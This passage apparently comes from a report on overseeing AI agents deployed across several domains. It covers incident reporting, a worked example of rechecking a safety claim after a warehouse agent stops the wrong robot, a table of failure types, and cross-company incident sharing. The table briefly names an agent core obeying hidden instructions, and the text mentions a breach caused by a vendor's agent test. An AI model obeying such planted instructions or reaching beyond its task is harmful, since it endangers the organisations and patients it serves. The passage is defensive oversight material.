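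A victim that does know of an incident may have to report it several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that one incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An agent that serves an office, a factory and a hospital could require even more reports, so the company should decide in advance who will file each one.

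Potential victims can prepare too. SANS asks whether an organisation's incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. A hospital should request the times and addresses involved, every command the agent ran, and a list of the files it read. It should also ask whether any of its data remains in the agent's memory or the vendor's training data.

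### Reopening the safety case in other domains

After an incident, the team that maintains the core has to find out which claim in the safety case was false and which other domains rely on it. Suppose the warehouse agent receives a fault alert about robot 11 and stops robot 17. Nobody is hurt, and work in one aisle halts for ten minutes. The team sends every domain a short record:

```
core version:     2026-11
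domain:           warehouse
type of task:     fault alert
request:          stop routine for robot 17 (should be robot 11)
engine decision:  allowed
claim affected:   wrong device in fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts
likely cause:     monitoring software shortened the fault codes
```

The claim rested on 2,995 test alerts without an error. If the warehouse had also handled 1,000 similar alerts, the combined record is one error in 3,995. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 in 1,000. The claim has therefore lost its support in the hospital as well, although nothing has gone wrong there. The hospital's safeguards for pumps do not depend on the claim, so the agent can keep working while the team plans a new test. Until that test is done, any domain where acting on the wrong device could injure someone should require approval for each request.

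How far an incident spreads depends on which part failed.

| What failed | Who rechecks the safety case | Precaution in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The core, for example by obeying a new kind of hidden instruction | Every domain that runs the version | Withdraw permission for irreversible actions |
| The policy engine, for example by losing a count after a restart | Every domain that uses the engine | Stop actions that depend on the faulty rule |
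| A source of facts, such as an outdated inventory | Domains that use the same source or make a similar assumption | Require approval for the affected devices |
| A rule, such as a missing ban | The domain that owns it; the others look for the same gap | Restrict the action in that domain |
| A human check, such as a doctor who missed an error | Domains with a similar approval step | Shorten the review queue |

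Each domain should rate the event by its own impact profile, because a mistake that the office may dismiss as trivial would be fatal on a hospital ward. Domains should rate requests that the engine refused in the same way. If a rule stops the office agent from deleting a backup, the office loses nothing, but another domain may lack that rule. Each domain should also report which of its other safeguards rely on the same model or data, since a shared cause can make several checks fail at once.

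Sharing incident information is harder between companies. A hospital may not know that a bank runs the same core, and it cannot pass on records that identify patients. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists incident sharing and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. Until those duties are settled, the supplier is often the only party that knows who runs each version. Each customer's contract should therefore require the supplier to report incidents from other customers, with the core version and the type of task, within a stated number of hours.
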